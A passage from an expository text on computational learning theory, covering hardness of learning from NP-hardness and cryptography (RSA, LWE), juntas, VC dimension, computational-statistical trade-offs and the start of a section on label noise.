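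A *Bayesian network* represents dependencies among variables with the same kind of graph as the causal graphs above. A variable's "parents" are the variables whose arrows point to it. A common way to learn a network is to score the possible graphs and look for the best. *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard* (Chickering, Heckerman and Meek, 2004) shows that finding a high-scoring graph is NP-hard even when the score favors the simplest graph able to represent the true distribution exactly, as any consistent score does once there is enough data. The conference version (Chickering, Meek and Heckerman, 2003) proves that the problem remains NP-hard if the learner can consult an oracle that reveals which variables are independent, and if each variable has at most k parents, for any k of at least 3. More data can't remove this difficulty, because the oracle already gives the learner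 facts about the distribution that it would otherwise have to estimate.

Regression has the same problem when the analyst must choose the variables. Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues (2002), in *Accuracy vs. Simplicity*, asked whether some set of at most k predictors reaches a given R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a linear regression explains. They proved that this question is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and belongs to NP. This holds even for R² = 1, where the fit must be perfect, so the difficulty does not depend on noise. For any fixed k, the analyst can try every set in polynomial time, but the polynomial's exponent rises with k. With 100 candidate variables, there are 161,700 sets of three and about 17 trillion sets of ten.

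Aragones and colleagues use the result to explain how one person can change another's mind without offering any new facts. In their opening dialogue, Ann thinks Russia might attack a Western country, and Bob asks her for examples of wars between democracies. She can think of hardly any. Ann already knew the history but had never tested the generalization that democracies rarely fight each other, and there are too many possible generalizations for anyone to test them all. But the theorem covers only the worst case, so it doesn't show that the patterns people miss in practice are the computationally hard ones.

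### Hardness for every form of answer

A hardness result for proper learners rules out only one form of answer, as 3-term DNFs show. A hardness result for improper learners is stronger because it rules out every form that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. Kearns and Valiant argue in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* that, for practical purposes, whether a family is learnable remains unresolved until someone finds an efficient algorithm or proves a result of this stronger kind.

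NP-hardness has been of little help here. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) describes a barrier that Applebaum, Barak and Xiao found in 2008. If certain standard types of reduction proved that improper learning is hard unless RP = NP, the *polynomial hierarchy*, a tower of complexity classes built on NP, would collapse, which most theorists believe it does not. Blanc and colleagues avoid the barrier by limiting the number of examples the learner gets as well as its running time. They construct a family of learning problems that are hard with few examples but easy with many.

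In cryptography, a *pseudorandom function family* contains one function for each secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but without it, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the function from one whose outputs are independent coin tosses, even if the algorithm can choose inputs and see the outputs.

No efficient learner can learn a family of pseudorandom functions. If one could do so with 90% accuracy, we could train it on examples from an unknown function and test its hypothesis on fresh inputs. The hypothesis would be right about 90% of the time if the function were pseudorandom, but only about half the time if the labels were coin tosses, since nothing can predict the unseen ones. The test would therefore tell the two kinds of function apart, which contradicts the definition of pseudorandomness. This argument holds whatever form the hypothesis takes.

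The learner here lacks computing time, not data. A 128-bit key gives 2¹²⁸ possible functions, and by the Occam bound, 918 examples are enough for a learner with unlimited time to reach 90% accuracy with 95% confidence.

Valiant's remark about ciphers rests on the same idea, but the argument applies to general circuits, which are far more powerful than the rules that learning theorists usually study. Kearns and Valiant looked for the simplest functions that are still hard to learn, and found them in public-key cryptography. In such a system, Alice publishes a method for encrypting messages and keeps secret the information needed to decrypt them. An eavesdropper, Eve, can encrypt as many messages of her own as she likes, and each encrypted message paired with its original is a labeled example of the decryption function. If Eve could learn that function efficiently, she could read the messages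 sent to Alice.

A toy version of the RSA cryptosystem illustrates this. Alice multiplies two secret primes, 5 and 11, and publishes the product, 55. To encrypt a message, Bob cubes it and takes the remainder after division by 55, so 2 becomes 8. Alice uses the primes to work out that she can decrypt by raising the encrypted message to the 27th power and taking the remainder again, which turns 8 back into 2. Real systems use primes with hundreds of digits, and nobody has published an efficient way to decrypt without knowing the primes.

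The label must be a single bit, so the last bit of the original message is used. An earlier theorem shows that predicting this bit even slightly better than chance is as hard as recovering the whole message. Learning therefore remains hard even if the hypothesis only has to predict slightly better than chance.

Kearns and Valiant made the target simpler by including part of the computation in each example. Raising 8 to the 27th power takes a long chain of multiplications, each of which depends on the one before, so they supplied the repeated squares as part of the input. Modulo 55, the numbers 8, 8², 8⁴, 8⁸ and 8¹⁶ are 8, 9, 26, 16 and 36. Eve can compute these without the key, so they reveal nothing about it. Since 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, the target now only has to multiply 8, 9, 16 and 36, and the secret is which numbers on the list to use.

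This function can be written as a Boolean formula of polynomial size. An efficient algorithm for learning such formulas would break RSA, whatever form its answers took. Kearns and Valiant proved the same for finite automata and for circuits with a constant number of layers of threshold units, which they describe as simplified neural networks.

### Rules that depend on a few attributes

A *k-junta* is a rule that depends on only k of the n attributes. Servedio gives an example with 1,000 attributes: "x₁ and not x₃₇₅, or x₈₈₈ and not x₁". This is a 3-junta because the other 997 attributes are irrelevant. Juntas describe a common situation in data analysis, where someone has recorded many attributes but only a few matter.

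The obvious algorithm tries every set of k attributes and checks whether any two examples agree on all k but have different labels. If so, no rule on those attributes can fit. If not, the algorithm records the observed labels in a table and fills any gaps arbitrarily. With n attributes, the number of sets grows roughly like $n^k$. The table below shows the number of examples and the time needed for 1,000 attributes, using the Occam bound at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 and a computer that checks a billion sets per second.

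| k | Sets to try | Examples that suffice | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 × 10⁸ | 275 | 0.17 seconds |
| 5 | 8.3 × 10¹² | 550 | 2.3 hours |
| 10 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 7,668 | 8.3 million years |

Finding the relevant attributes one at a time would be much faster, and this works for some juntas. If changing an attribute from 0 to 1 can never change the label from 1 to 0, and the inputs are uniformly random, then each relevant attribute is correlated with the label. But the target may be the parity of its k attributes. Knowing k − 1 of them then gives only an even chance of guessing the label, so a search through smaller sets finds nothing. Gaussian elimination can find a pure parity, but a junta may combine parities with other operations.

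The difficulty also disappears if the learner can choose its inputs. Suppose it has two inputs with different labels. It changes the first to match the second on half of the attributes where they differ, then asks for the new input's label. That label must differ from one of the two original labels, so the learner keeps the new input and the original with the opposite label, and repeats. With 1,000 attributes, ten questions are enough to reach two inputs that differ in a single attribute, which must be relevant. Servedio reports that this approach learns k-juntas in time polynomial in n and $2^k$. With random examples, a learner could be very unlikely to see two inputs that differ in just one attribute.

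When inputs are uniformly random, the fastest known algorithm, by Gregory Valiant, takes about $n^{0.6k}$ steps. For 1,000 attributes and k = 10, that is 10¹⁸ steps, compared with 10³⁰ for an algorithm that takes $n^k$ steps, ignoring constant factors. Servedio knew of no algorithm faster than $n^k$ for arbitrary input distributions.

*New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (Beretta, 2025) could still cite a proof that arbitrary distributions require $n^{\Omega(k)}$ steps, meaning at least n raised to some constant multiple of k. That proof assumed a randomized version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026, so it no longer establishes the bound.

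### Near-matching hardness for juntas and decision trees

A month later, Vardi (2026) used a different assumption to derive lower bounds in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, with help from GPT-6 Astra. The bounds apply to improper learners and correct labels, but they assume that the learner must work for any distribution of examples.

The assumption concerns *learning with errors* (LWE), a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography. A secret list s contains n numbers modulo q. Each sample consists of a random list a and the value of a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ plus a small random error, all modulo q. The task is to distinguish these samples from completely random numbers. Vardi sets q = n², uses on the order of n log n samples, and counts an algorithm as successful if its probability of answering "LWE" differs by more than 1/10 between the two cases.

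The results come in two versions, depending on how hard LWE is. In the table, N is the number of attributes, n is the length of the LWE secret, logarithms are to base 2, and o(n) means anything that grows more slowly than n.

| No LWE algorithm runs in time | No polynomial-time learner for k-juntas if k grows | No learner for (log N)-juntas runs in time |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{o(n)}$ | faster than log log N · log log log N | $N^{o(\log N/(\log\log N)^2)}$ |
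| $2^{O(n^\beta)}$, for one fixed β between 1/2 and 1 | at least as fast as $(\log N)^{1/\beta-1}(\log\log N)^2$ | $2^{O((\log N/\log\log N)^{2\beta})}$ |

With β = 2/3, the threshold in the second row is √(log N) · (log log N)². Both thresholds are below log N, so polynomial-time learning fails even for juntas with fewer than log N relevant attributes.

The running times excluded in the first row come close to that of the best known algorithm, which tries every set of log N attributes in $N^{O(\log N)}$ steps. The exponents differ only by a factor of (log log N)². More generally, for k up to about log N and under mild conditions on how k grows, the stronger assumption excludes learners that take $N^{o(k/(\log k \,\log\log N))}$ steps. If that assumption is true, every algorithm has some distributions on which it can't do much better than brute force.

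These bounds also apply to decision trees, because a tree that tests all k relevant attributes has at most $2^k$ leaves. Setting k = log N gives trees with at most N leaves, which Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's 1989 algorithm learns in $N^{O(\log N)}$ steps. The same small gap separates that time from the lower bound. Hancock's theorem had excluded only learners that output small trees. For improper learners, Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson had already proved in 2010 that juntas with about log N relevant attributes are hard, but they relied on two assumptions that they had introduced themselves. LWE has had much more scrutiny, though that does not establish that it is as hard as Vardi needs.

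The proof follows the same plan as Kearns and Valiant's, with an encryption scheme by Oded Regev in place of RSA. The public key is a set of LWE samples. To encrypt a bit, the sender adds up a random selection of the samples and, if the bit is 1, adds about q/2 to the final value. Anyone who knows s can subtract its contribution and see whether the remainder is close to 0 or to q/2, because the small errors don't add up to enough to confuse the two. As before, anyone with the public key can produce labeled examples of decryption.

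Decryption uses every number in the encrypted message, so it is not yet a junta with few relevant attributes. Vardi therefore replaces the message with tables. In the simplest case, each number in the message becomes a list of its products with every possible secret number. If q = 5 and the number is 3, the list is 0, 3, 1, 4, 2. If the secret number in that position is 2, decryption always reads the third entry. The entries change from one message to the next, but the positions that decryption reads depend only on the secret, so those positions are the relevant attributes.

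Larger tables reduce the number of entries that decryption must read. Vardi divides the message into blocks of t numbers and lists the result for each of the $q^t$ possible secret blocks, so decryption reads one entry per block, or about n/t entries, plus the message's final value. Rounding the entries reduces the number of bits further and is safe because 0 and q/2 are far apart.

An attacker can now use a junta learner to distinguish LWE samples from random ones. The attacker uses the samples as a public key, encrypts random bits, builds the tables and trains the learner on them, then tests it on a newly encrypted bit. The learner usually predicts the bit correctly if the samples are LWE, but does no better than chance if they are random, because the encrypted message then contains almost no information about the bit.

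The size of the tables also explains why the proof needs such a strong assumption. To leave only about log n · log log n relevant bits, the tables must have roughly $2^{cn}$ entries for some constant c. A learner that runs in time polynomial in the size of the tables therefore takes time exponential in n. An LWE algorithm that slow would not be surprising, so Vardi has to rule out algorithms that take this long, as well as polynomial-time ones.

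The bounds don't rule out efficient algorithms for very small juntas or for uniformly distributed inputs. Vardi leaves open whether juntas with on the order of log log N relevant attributes are hard to learn, and whether learning becomes hard as soon as k grows with N at all. The proof computes all the entries in each table from the same few numbers, so its inputs are far from uniformly random. For uniform inputs, Beretta describes a reduction in the opposite direction, in which an efficient algorithm for finding a parity of k attributes from noisy labels would also learn k-juntas.

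## Scarce examples: what they leave undecided and what extra ones save

The Occam bound gives a number of examples after which a learner may output any hypothesis that fits them. With fewer examples, some of the hypotheses that fit may be badly wrong, and no amount of computing can tell them apart from the target. A sample can also contain enough information to determine a good rule but too little for a fast algorithm to find it.

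### A parity after fifteen examples

The version space, the set of hypotheses consistent with the examples, starts with all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 parities on 20 attributes. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2 in the unknowns s₁, …, s₂₀. An example is *independent* of the earlier ones if its input is not a sum modulo 2 of some of their inputs. Exactly half of the remaining parities satisfy an independent example, whatever its label, so fifteen independent examples leave 2⁵ = 32 parities.

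Any two of those 32 parities disagree on half of all inputs. Suppose x₁ belongs to one parity's subset but not to the other's. Changing x₁ flips the output of the first parity but not the second. If we pair up the inputs that differ only in x₁, the two parities agree on exactly one input in each pair. So if inputs are uniformly distributed, a learner that picks the wrong parity does no better than random guessing.

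The examples already determine some labels. If the learner adds up inputs it has seen, attribute by attribute and modulo 2, the label of the sum is the sum of their labels modulo 2. Fifteen independent inputs have 2¹⁵ such sums, or one in 32 of all inputs. On any input that is not such a sum, 16 of the remaining parities output 1 and 16 output 0. The last column of the table gives the lowest error a learner can expect on uniformly distributed inputs if the remaining parities are equally likely.

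| Independent examples | Parities left | Share of inputs with settled labels | Lowest expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 0.0001% | 50% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 49.95% |
| 15 | 32 | 3.1% | 48.4% |
| 18 | 4 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 19 | 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 20 | 1 | 100% | 0% |

Three quarters of the necessary data therefore barely improves accuracy. Random examples are usually independent until the last few. The first 15 are all independent about 97% of the time, while finding the last missing equation takes two examples on average. A learner needs about 21.6 uniformly random examples on average to determine the parity.

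For conjunctions, by contrast, the number of hypotheses an example eliminates depends on its label. There are about 3.5 billion conjunctions on 20 attributes, and any one input satisfies 2²⁰ of them. If the first example is positive, about a million conjunctions remain. If it is negative, it eliminates only that million, or 0.03% of the total. But a large version space does less harm here. A conjunction with ten or more conditions outputs 1 on at most one input in 1,024, so any two of them disagree on at most 0.2% of inputs. We therefore can't judge how wrong the learner may be from the number of remaining hypotheses alone.

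### The VC dimension

Counting hypotheses also fails when there are infinitely many. One example is the class of rules that output 1 if a single measurement, such as an animal's weight, is at least some threshold θ. Because θ can take infinitely many values, the Occam bound is infinite, yet these rules are easy to learn.

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published a better measure in 1971. A hypothesis space *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of labeling them, it contains a hypothesis that produces those labels. The *VC dimension* of H is the size of the largest set that H shatters.

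- For thresholds it is 1. Moving θ can give a single weight either label, but no threshold labels the lighter of two animals 1 and the heavier 0.
- For parities on n attributes it is n. Take the n inputs that each contain a single 1. The label of the i-th is sᵢ, so some parity produces any labels we like. No set of n + 1 inputs will do, since it has 2ⁿ⁺¹ labelings and there are only 2ⁿ parities.
- For halfspaces on n attributes it is n + 1. With two numerical attributes, a straight line can separate three corners of a triangle in every possible way, but it can't separate one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair.

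The argument for parities also shows that the VC dimension is never more than log₂ |H|. It can be much less, as it is for thresholds.

In 1989, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved that the VC dimension determines how many examples PAC learning requires if computing time is unlimited. In the sharpest form now known, a hypothesis space of VC dimension d requires, up to a constant factor,

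$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(d + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples, and the best learner needs no more than that.

To see why d/ε examples are necessary, suppose H shatters d inputs. One has probability 1 − 4ε, and each of the other d − 1, the rare inputs, has probability 4ε/(d − 1). A coin toss decides each rare input's label. Whatever the labels are, some hypothesis in H produces them, so it could be the target.

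Now let the learner draw (d − 1)/(8ε) examples. On average, (d − 1)/2 of them are rare inputs, so at least half of the rare inputs remain unseen. The learner can only guess their labels, and half of its guesses will be wrong. Its expected error is therefore at least

$$4\varepsilon \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \varepsilon .$$

This average covers all the coin tosses, so for at least one target in H the learner's expected error is ε or more. A more careful argument gives a bound of the same form, but with a smaller constant, for the PAC requirement.

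This is the no-free-lunch argument confined to d inputs. H may exclude nearly every rule on the full set of inputs, but it allows every labeling of a set that it shatters, so its bias doesn't help there. For halfspaces on 100 attributes and ε = 0.1, the calculation gives 125 examples, far below the Occam bound of 69,345.

### Choosing the examples

A learner that can choose its own inputs and ask for their labels may need far fewer examples than one that receives them at random. Suppose the target is a threshold θ and inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A learner with random examples can set its threshold at the smallest value labeled 1. Its error exceeds ε only if all m examples miss the stretch of length ε just above θ, which happens with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. To keep this probability below δ = 0.05 for ε = 0.001, it needs 2,995 examples.

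A learner that chooses its examples can first ask for the label of 0.5. If the label is 1, θ lies in the lower half of the range, and otherwise in the upper half. The learner then asks about the midpoint of that half and keeps halving the interval in this way. After k questions the remaining interval has length $2^{-k}$, so ten questions bring the error below 0.001. In general, reaching error ε takes about log₂(1/ε) chosen examples, or a number of random examples proportional to 1/ε. For an error of one in a million, the learner needs 20 questions or about three million random examples.

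The learner can make a similar saving even if it doesn't know the distribution, as long as unlabeled inputs are easy to get. It draws 2,995 inputs without labels and sorts them. The boundary between 0s and 1s has 2,996 possible positions, so the learner can find it by binary search after asking for at most twelve labels, and can then infer the rest. This helps when a person has to supply each label, as when a doctor reads scans.

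How many labels the learner saves by choosing its questions depends on the family of rules. Random examples identify a parity on 20 attributes with about 22 labels. No sequence of questions can identify every such parity with fewer than 20, because there are $2^{20}$ of them and k yes/no answers can distinguish at most $2^k$ rules.

Choosing examples can even be worse than drawing them at random. Suppose the rule outputs 1 on exactly one of a million possible inputs. A learner that asks about inputs one by one may need almost a million questions, because each answer of 0 eliminates only one candidate. Random examples show which inputs are common. If the special input has probability above 0.1, it appears among 29 random examples at least 95% of the time. If its probability is lower, a rule that always outputs 0 is accurate enough, because it is wrong less than 10% of the time.

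### Exchanging data for speed

Learning 3-term DNFs as 3-CNFs is faster but raises the Occam bound from thousands of examples to millions. This doesn't prove that fast learning needs more data, because both figures are upper bounds and another fast learner might manage with fewer examples. A proof has to show that every fast learner fails on a small sample and that some fast learner succeeds on a larger one. The range of sample sizes in between is a *computational-statistical gap*.

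Blumer and colleagues suggested at the end of their 1989 paper that such trade-offs might exist. They had shown how many examples are enough to determine a good hypothesis, but the obvious way to find one was to check every hypothesis in H. According to Blanc and colleagues, Blumer's group thought the theory would have to address this to be useful in applications.

Scott Decatur, Oded Goldreich and Dana Ron proved the first trade-offs of this kind, in a paper published in 2000. They constructed a family with a small VC dimension for which, under cryptographic assumptions, a fast learner needs many more examples than a slow one.

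A simplified family shows how this can happen. It modifies the pseudorandom functions with 128-bit keys from the previous section so that one input in 100,000 has a bit of the key as its label. These inputs have a recognizable format and specify the bit's position, from 1 to 128. All other labels are outputs of the original function, and the inputs are uniformly random.

There are still only 2¹²⁸ rules, so 918 examples remain enough for a learner with unlimited time. A fast learner with 918 examples has less than a 1% chance of seeing even one bit of the key, and without the key it can't predict the function's outputs. After about 70 million examples, it will typically have seen all 128 bits and can use them to compute everything else.

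This differs from learning to decrypt RSA, where extra examples did not help. A lower bound is enough to prove that a problem is intractable. Proving a trade-off also requires an algorithm, because it takes a family that is hard to learn from few examples and easy to learn from more.

Cryptographic constructions tend to be artificial, but Daniely and colleagues found a trade-off between examples and computing time in a more natural problem, learning halfspaces over sparse inputs. Each input has n attributes with values −1, 0 or 1, and at most three of them are nonzero. The learning is agnostic, so the data need not fit any halfspace exactly. About n/ε² examples are enough for a learner with unlimited time, while their efficient algorithm uses about n²/ε². They proved that no efficient learner can succeed with a constant multiple of n/ε² examples, assuming that no efficient algorithm can certify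 that random 3-SAT formulas are unsatisfiable.

### A family built from satisfiability

The proofs of these trade-offs all assume that some problem is hard on random instances. In 2025, Guy Blanc, Caleb Koch, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan proved a trade-off assuming only that NP problems are hard in the worst case.

Their construction stores a solution to a SAT formula in the labels of a rule. Let φ be a formula on n variables. If φ is satisfiable, the construction takes its first satisfying assignment in dictionary order and encodes it with an *error-correcting code*, which turns the n bits into a string of cn bits, where c is a constant. A fast decoder can recover the original bits even if a small fixed fraction of the string is wrong.

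There is one rule for each formula. An input consists of a formula ψ and a position i, and the rule for φ is

$$f_\varphi(\psi, i) = \begin{cases} \text{bit } i \text{ of the encoded assignment for } \varphi & \text{if } \psi = \varphi \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If φ is unsatisfiable, its rule always outputs 0.

For example, let φ be "(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₂ or x₃)". The assignments 000, 001 and 010 fail, so the first satisfying assignment is 011. A simple code that repeats each bit three times turns 011 into 000111111, although the proof needs a code that tolerates more errors. The rule for φ outputs 1 on the six inputs that pair φ with a position from 4 to 9, and 0 on all other inputs.

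The VC dimension of this family is 1. If position i of the encoded assignment for φ is 1, then the rule for φ gives the input (φ, i) the label 1, and every other rule gives it 0. The family therefore shatters this single input, but it cannot shatter two. If two inputs contain different formulas, no rule labels both of them 1. If they contain the same formula φ, every rule except the one for φ labels both 0, so at most two of the four possible labelings occur.

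**Why a few examples are enough for a slow learner.** A single example labeled 1 reveals φ, because only inputs that contain φ can have that label. The learner then tries all 2ⁿ assignments in order and encodes the first one that satisfies φ, which gives it the exact target. If it never sees an example labeled 1, it outputs the rule that is always 0. As with the single special input, 29 examples are enough for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, however long the formulas are. The Occam bound can be much larger. If a formula takes 1,000 bits to write down, there may be up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules, and the bound is 6,962 examples.

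**Why more examples make learning fast.** Another learner simply stores every input that it sees labeled 1 and outputs 0 on the rest. The target outputs 1 on at most cn inputs, so for any given target this learner has at most $2^{cn}$ possible outputs. By the same union bound as before, it succeeds after

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(cn\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples. With 100 variables, a code that triples the length and the same ε and δ, that is 2,110 examples. The learner never decodes anything or looks for a satisfying assignment. The code matters here only because it keeps the encoded assignment, and so the number of inputs labeled 1, proportional to n.

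**Why a fast learner can't manage with very few.** Suppose a fast learner needed only m examples. We could use it to decide whether a formula φ is satisfiable:

1. Choose m positions at random and pair each with φ to make m inputs.
2. Their labels should be bits of an encoded solution that we don't have, so try all $2^m$ ways of labeling them.
3. For each labeling, run the learner and use its hypothesis to predict all cn bits of the encoded solution.
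4. Decode the predicted string and check whether the resulting assignment satisfies φ.

If φ is satisfiable, one of the labelings is correct. Given that labeling, the learner will usually find a hypothesis that is wrong on only a small fraction of positions. The decoder corrects those mistakes and produces a satisfying assignment. If φ is unsatisfiable, no assignment passes the check in step 4. The procedure can therefore err only by rejecting a satisfiable formula, as the definition of RP requires.

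Without the code, the learner's small errors would break the reduction. If the labels were the bits of the assignment itself, a hypothesis with 95% accuracy could get five of 100 variables wrong. There are about 75 million ways to choose those five, and the number of ways to choose 5% of the variables grows exponentially with the number of variables.

The reduction's running time depends mainly on the $2^m$ labelings. Ten examples require 1,024 runs of the learner, and 29 require about 537 million. The reduction must be useless with 2,110 examples, because a fast learner exists for that many. This dependence on m also lets the proof avoid the barrier to basing the hardness of improper learning on NP-hardness. If m is at most a constant times log n, then $2^m$ is polynomial in n, and a polynomial-time learner would put SAT in RP.

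Blanc and colleagues arrive at the following theorem for a family of VC dimension 1:

- An algorithm that takes $2^{O(n)}$ time can learn the family from O(1/ε) examples.
- If RP ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn it from O(log n) examples, even to a certain fixed accuracy.
- An algorithm can learn it from O(n/ε) examples in O(n/ε) time.

The introduction states the result under the assumption that P ≠ NP. The formal version needs RP ≠ NP, a slightly stronger assumption, because learners are randomized. Either way, the theorem leaves a wide range of sample sizes undecided. With (log n)² examples, the reduction takes more than polynomial time, so a fast learner for samples of that size would not contradict RP ≠ NP.

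### What the VC dimension cannot predict

The theorem completes an equivalence between learning and RP = NP. Pitt and Valiant had already observed one direction. If RP = NP, an efficient algorithm can find a consistent hypothesis in almost any family theorists study, so it needs only as many examples as the VC dimension requires, up to a constant factor.

The precise condition is that the family is *NP-enumerable*, meaning that an efficient algorithm with an oracle for NP questions can produce any rule in the family. For the family built from SAT, the algorithm uses the oracle to check whether φ has a satisfying assignment in the first half of the dictionary order, then keeps halving the range, as in the search for a threshold. After about n questions it has the first satisfying assignment and can write the rule as a decision tree with O(n) leaves.

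For the other direction, assume RP ≠ NP. The family built from SAT has VC dimension 1, so any function of its VC dimension is constant in n. But even O(log n) examples are too few for a polynomial-time learner. The VC dimension determines the number of examples needed when running time is unlimited. But unless RP = NP, no formula based on the VC dimension alone can predict how many examples a polynomial-time learner needs, even for NP-enumerable families.

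Blanc and colleagues extend the result to *online learning*, in which a learner predicts labels one at a time and finds out after each prediction whether it was right. A slow learner for the same family makes at most one mistake, because it predicts 0 until it is wrong, and the input it got wrong reveals φ. A fast learner that memorizes inputs labeled 1 may make up to cn mistakes. If RP ≠ NP, no learner that takes polynomial time per prediction can keep its mistakes to O(log n).

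### The versions with stronger premises

A sharper version of the theorem assumed a randomized form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and placed the transition at a number of examples proportional to n. Learning would take exponential time below some constant multiple of n and would be fast with a larger multiple. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis, so this version rests on a false assumption.

If the family uses only 3-SAT formulas, the conclusion fails too. Once the slow learner has seen an example labeled 1, it can run the new 3-SAT algorithm instead of trying every assignment. It sets x₁ to 0, tests whether the formula is still satisfiable, changes x₁ to 1 if it isn't, and then does the same for x₂ and so on. After n tests it has the first satisfying assignment. For any constant b > 0, the total time is less than $2^{bn}$ once n is large enough, and the learner still uses O(1/ε) examples.

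A weaker premise would preserve most of the result. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes a return to a hypothesis from 1990 and proves it equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT on n variables in $2^{n^{1-\gamma}}$ steps for any constant γ > 0. In the reduction from SAT, the randomized form of this hypothesis would mean that a polynomial-time learner needs more than $n^{1-\gamma}$ examples for every γ > 0, so the transition would still come close to n.

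To get gaps larger than a factor of n, Blanc and colleagues replaced SAT with problems from NTIME(p(n)), the class of problems whose solutions take p(n) steps to check. Here p can be any polynomial, such as n¹⁰⁰. Trying every possible solution takes about $2^{p(n)}$ steps, and they assumed that some problem in the class requires $2^{\Omega(p(n))}$ steps even for randomized algorithms. Under this assumption, a slow learner would still need only O(1/ε) examples, while a fast one would need a number proportional to p(n).

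That assumption is false as well. Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, proved in November that every problem in NTIME(t) has an algorithm that takes

$$2^{O(t/\sqrt{\log t})}$$

steps. Carmen Strassle is an author of both papers. The exponent grows more slowly than t, so for every polynomial p(n) of at least n, the algorithm is eventually faster than the assumption allows.

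The simulation did not follow directly from the new 3-SAT algorithm, because the best known translation of a t-step computation into 3-SAT produces about t log t variables. With that many, the new algorithm takes longer than trying every possible solution. Strassle and Subercaseaux instead divide the computation into stretches of b steps and the machine's memory tapes into blocks of b cells. They arrange for the machine to move between blocks only at the end of a stretch. Then they try all $2^{O(t/b)}$ possible patterns of movement between blocks. For each pattern, they write a set of constraints with only O(t) variables and solve it with a more general form of the new algorithm.

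With this simulation, weaker assumptions would also give almost the whole gap. If some problem in NTIME(p(n)) requires more than $2^{p(n)^{1-\gamma}}$ steps for every γ > 0, a polynomial-time learner would need more than $p(n)^{1-\gamma}$ examples.

The larger gaps matter for a variant in which inputs are uniformly distributed. In the original family, a uniformly random input almost never contains the right formula, so a rule that always outputs 0 is accurate enough. Blanc and colleagues therefore let every input reveal a bit of the encoded solution, with the label depending only on the position i. An example no longer reveals which problem the rule belongs to, so the VC dimension may now be as high as n. For a gap to appear, p(n) must therefore be much larger than n. A modest premise is enough for this. If some problem in NTIME(n²) cannot be solved in $2^{O(n)}$ steps with randomness, then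 no polynomial-time learner can succeed with O(n) examples. Strassle and Subercaseaux's simulation takes longer than $2^{O(n)}$ steps on such problems, so it doesn't contradict this premise.

### Gaps in statistical problems

The family built from SAT would not come up in practice, and its existence does not show that trade-offs are common. Blanc and colleagues suggest testing their method on *decision lists*, which are chains of "if … then … else" rules. Theorists have long conjectured that decision lists have a similar gap.

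Statisticians have found apparent gaps in many problems that they did not design to produce them. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) describe three regimes in *High-Dimensional Statistics*. When the signal is too weak or the sample too small, no method can succeed. With more data or a stronger signal, some method can succeed, but no known polynomial-time algorithm does. With still more data or an even stronger signal, efficient algorithms work.

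One of their examples is finding a hidden direction in p dimensions from noisy four-way tables of numbers, called order-4 tensors. About p tables contain enough information to find it, but the efficient methods they describe need about p². For 100 dimensions, that is roughly 100 tables compared with 10,000, ignoring constants. The evidence that no efficient algorithm can do better is weaker than a proof that assumes RP ≠ NP. It consists of reductions from problems believed to be hard on average and proofs that particular kinds of algorithm fail.

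Polynomial time may also be too generous a standard for calling a problem easy. *Sum-of-squares* methods solve a series of increasingly accurate approximations to a problem, and in theory they often achieve nearly the best possible accuracy in polynomial time. But Maleki and colleagues quote an estimate that the sixth level of the series would need about a petabyte of memory for a problem with 100 variables. They consider it largely an open question when more samples can make up for limited computation.

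When extra data makes a fast algorithm possible, it may also have other benefits. In some tensor problems, the conditions under which known efficient algorithms work also make their estimates approximately normally distributed, so an analyst can calculate confidence intervals without first correcting them for bias.

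## Label noise: why fitting the data becomes a question of probability

The learners described so far reject any hypothesis that disagrees with even one example, so a single wrong label can make them reject the target.

In an earlier example, the conjunction learner recovered the target rule, "x₁ and not x₃", from four examples. Suppose the second example, 0100, is mislabeled as 1 instead of 0. The learner treats it as positive and removes x₁, so only "not x₃" is left after all four examples. This rule fits every label, including the wrong one that the target contradicts, but it misclassifies a quarter of uniformly distributed inputs.

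As the sample grows, the target rule becomes less likely to fit every example. The Occam bound for conjunctions on 100 attributes was 1,129 examples. If 1% of labels are wrong, the target fits all the examples in only about one in 85,000 samples of that size. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, pointed out that one wrong label can leave no consistent rule in H. If the same input appears twice with different labels, no rule of any form fits both examples.

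### Scoring instead of eliminating

With noisy data, a learner can ask how probable the labels would be if a given hypothesis were the target. Suppose noise flips each label independently with probability η, the *noise rate*, which is below 1/2. Let k be the number of examples, out of m, whose labels disagree with hypothesis h. If h is the target, noise must have flipped exactly those k labels and spared the other m − k. The probability of this is the *likelihood* of h:

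$$\eta^k(1-\eta)^{m-k} = (1-\eta)^m\left(\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)^k.$$

The factor $(1-\eta)^m$ is the same for every hypothesis. The fraction $\eta/(1-\eta)$ is less than 1, so each extra disagreement lowers the likelihood. The most likely hypothesis is therefore the one with the fewest disagreements, and the learner can rank hypotheses this way without knowing $\eta$.

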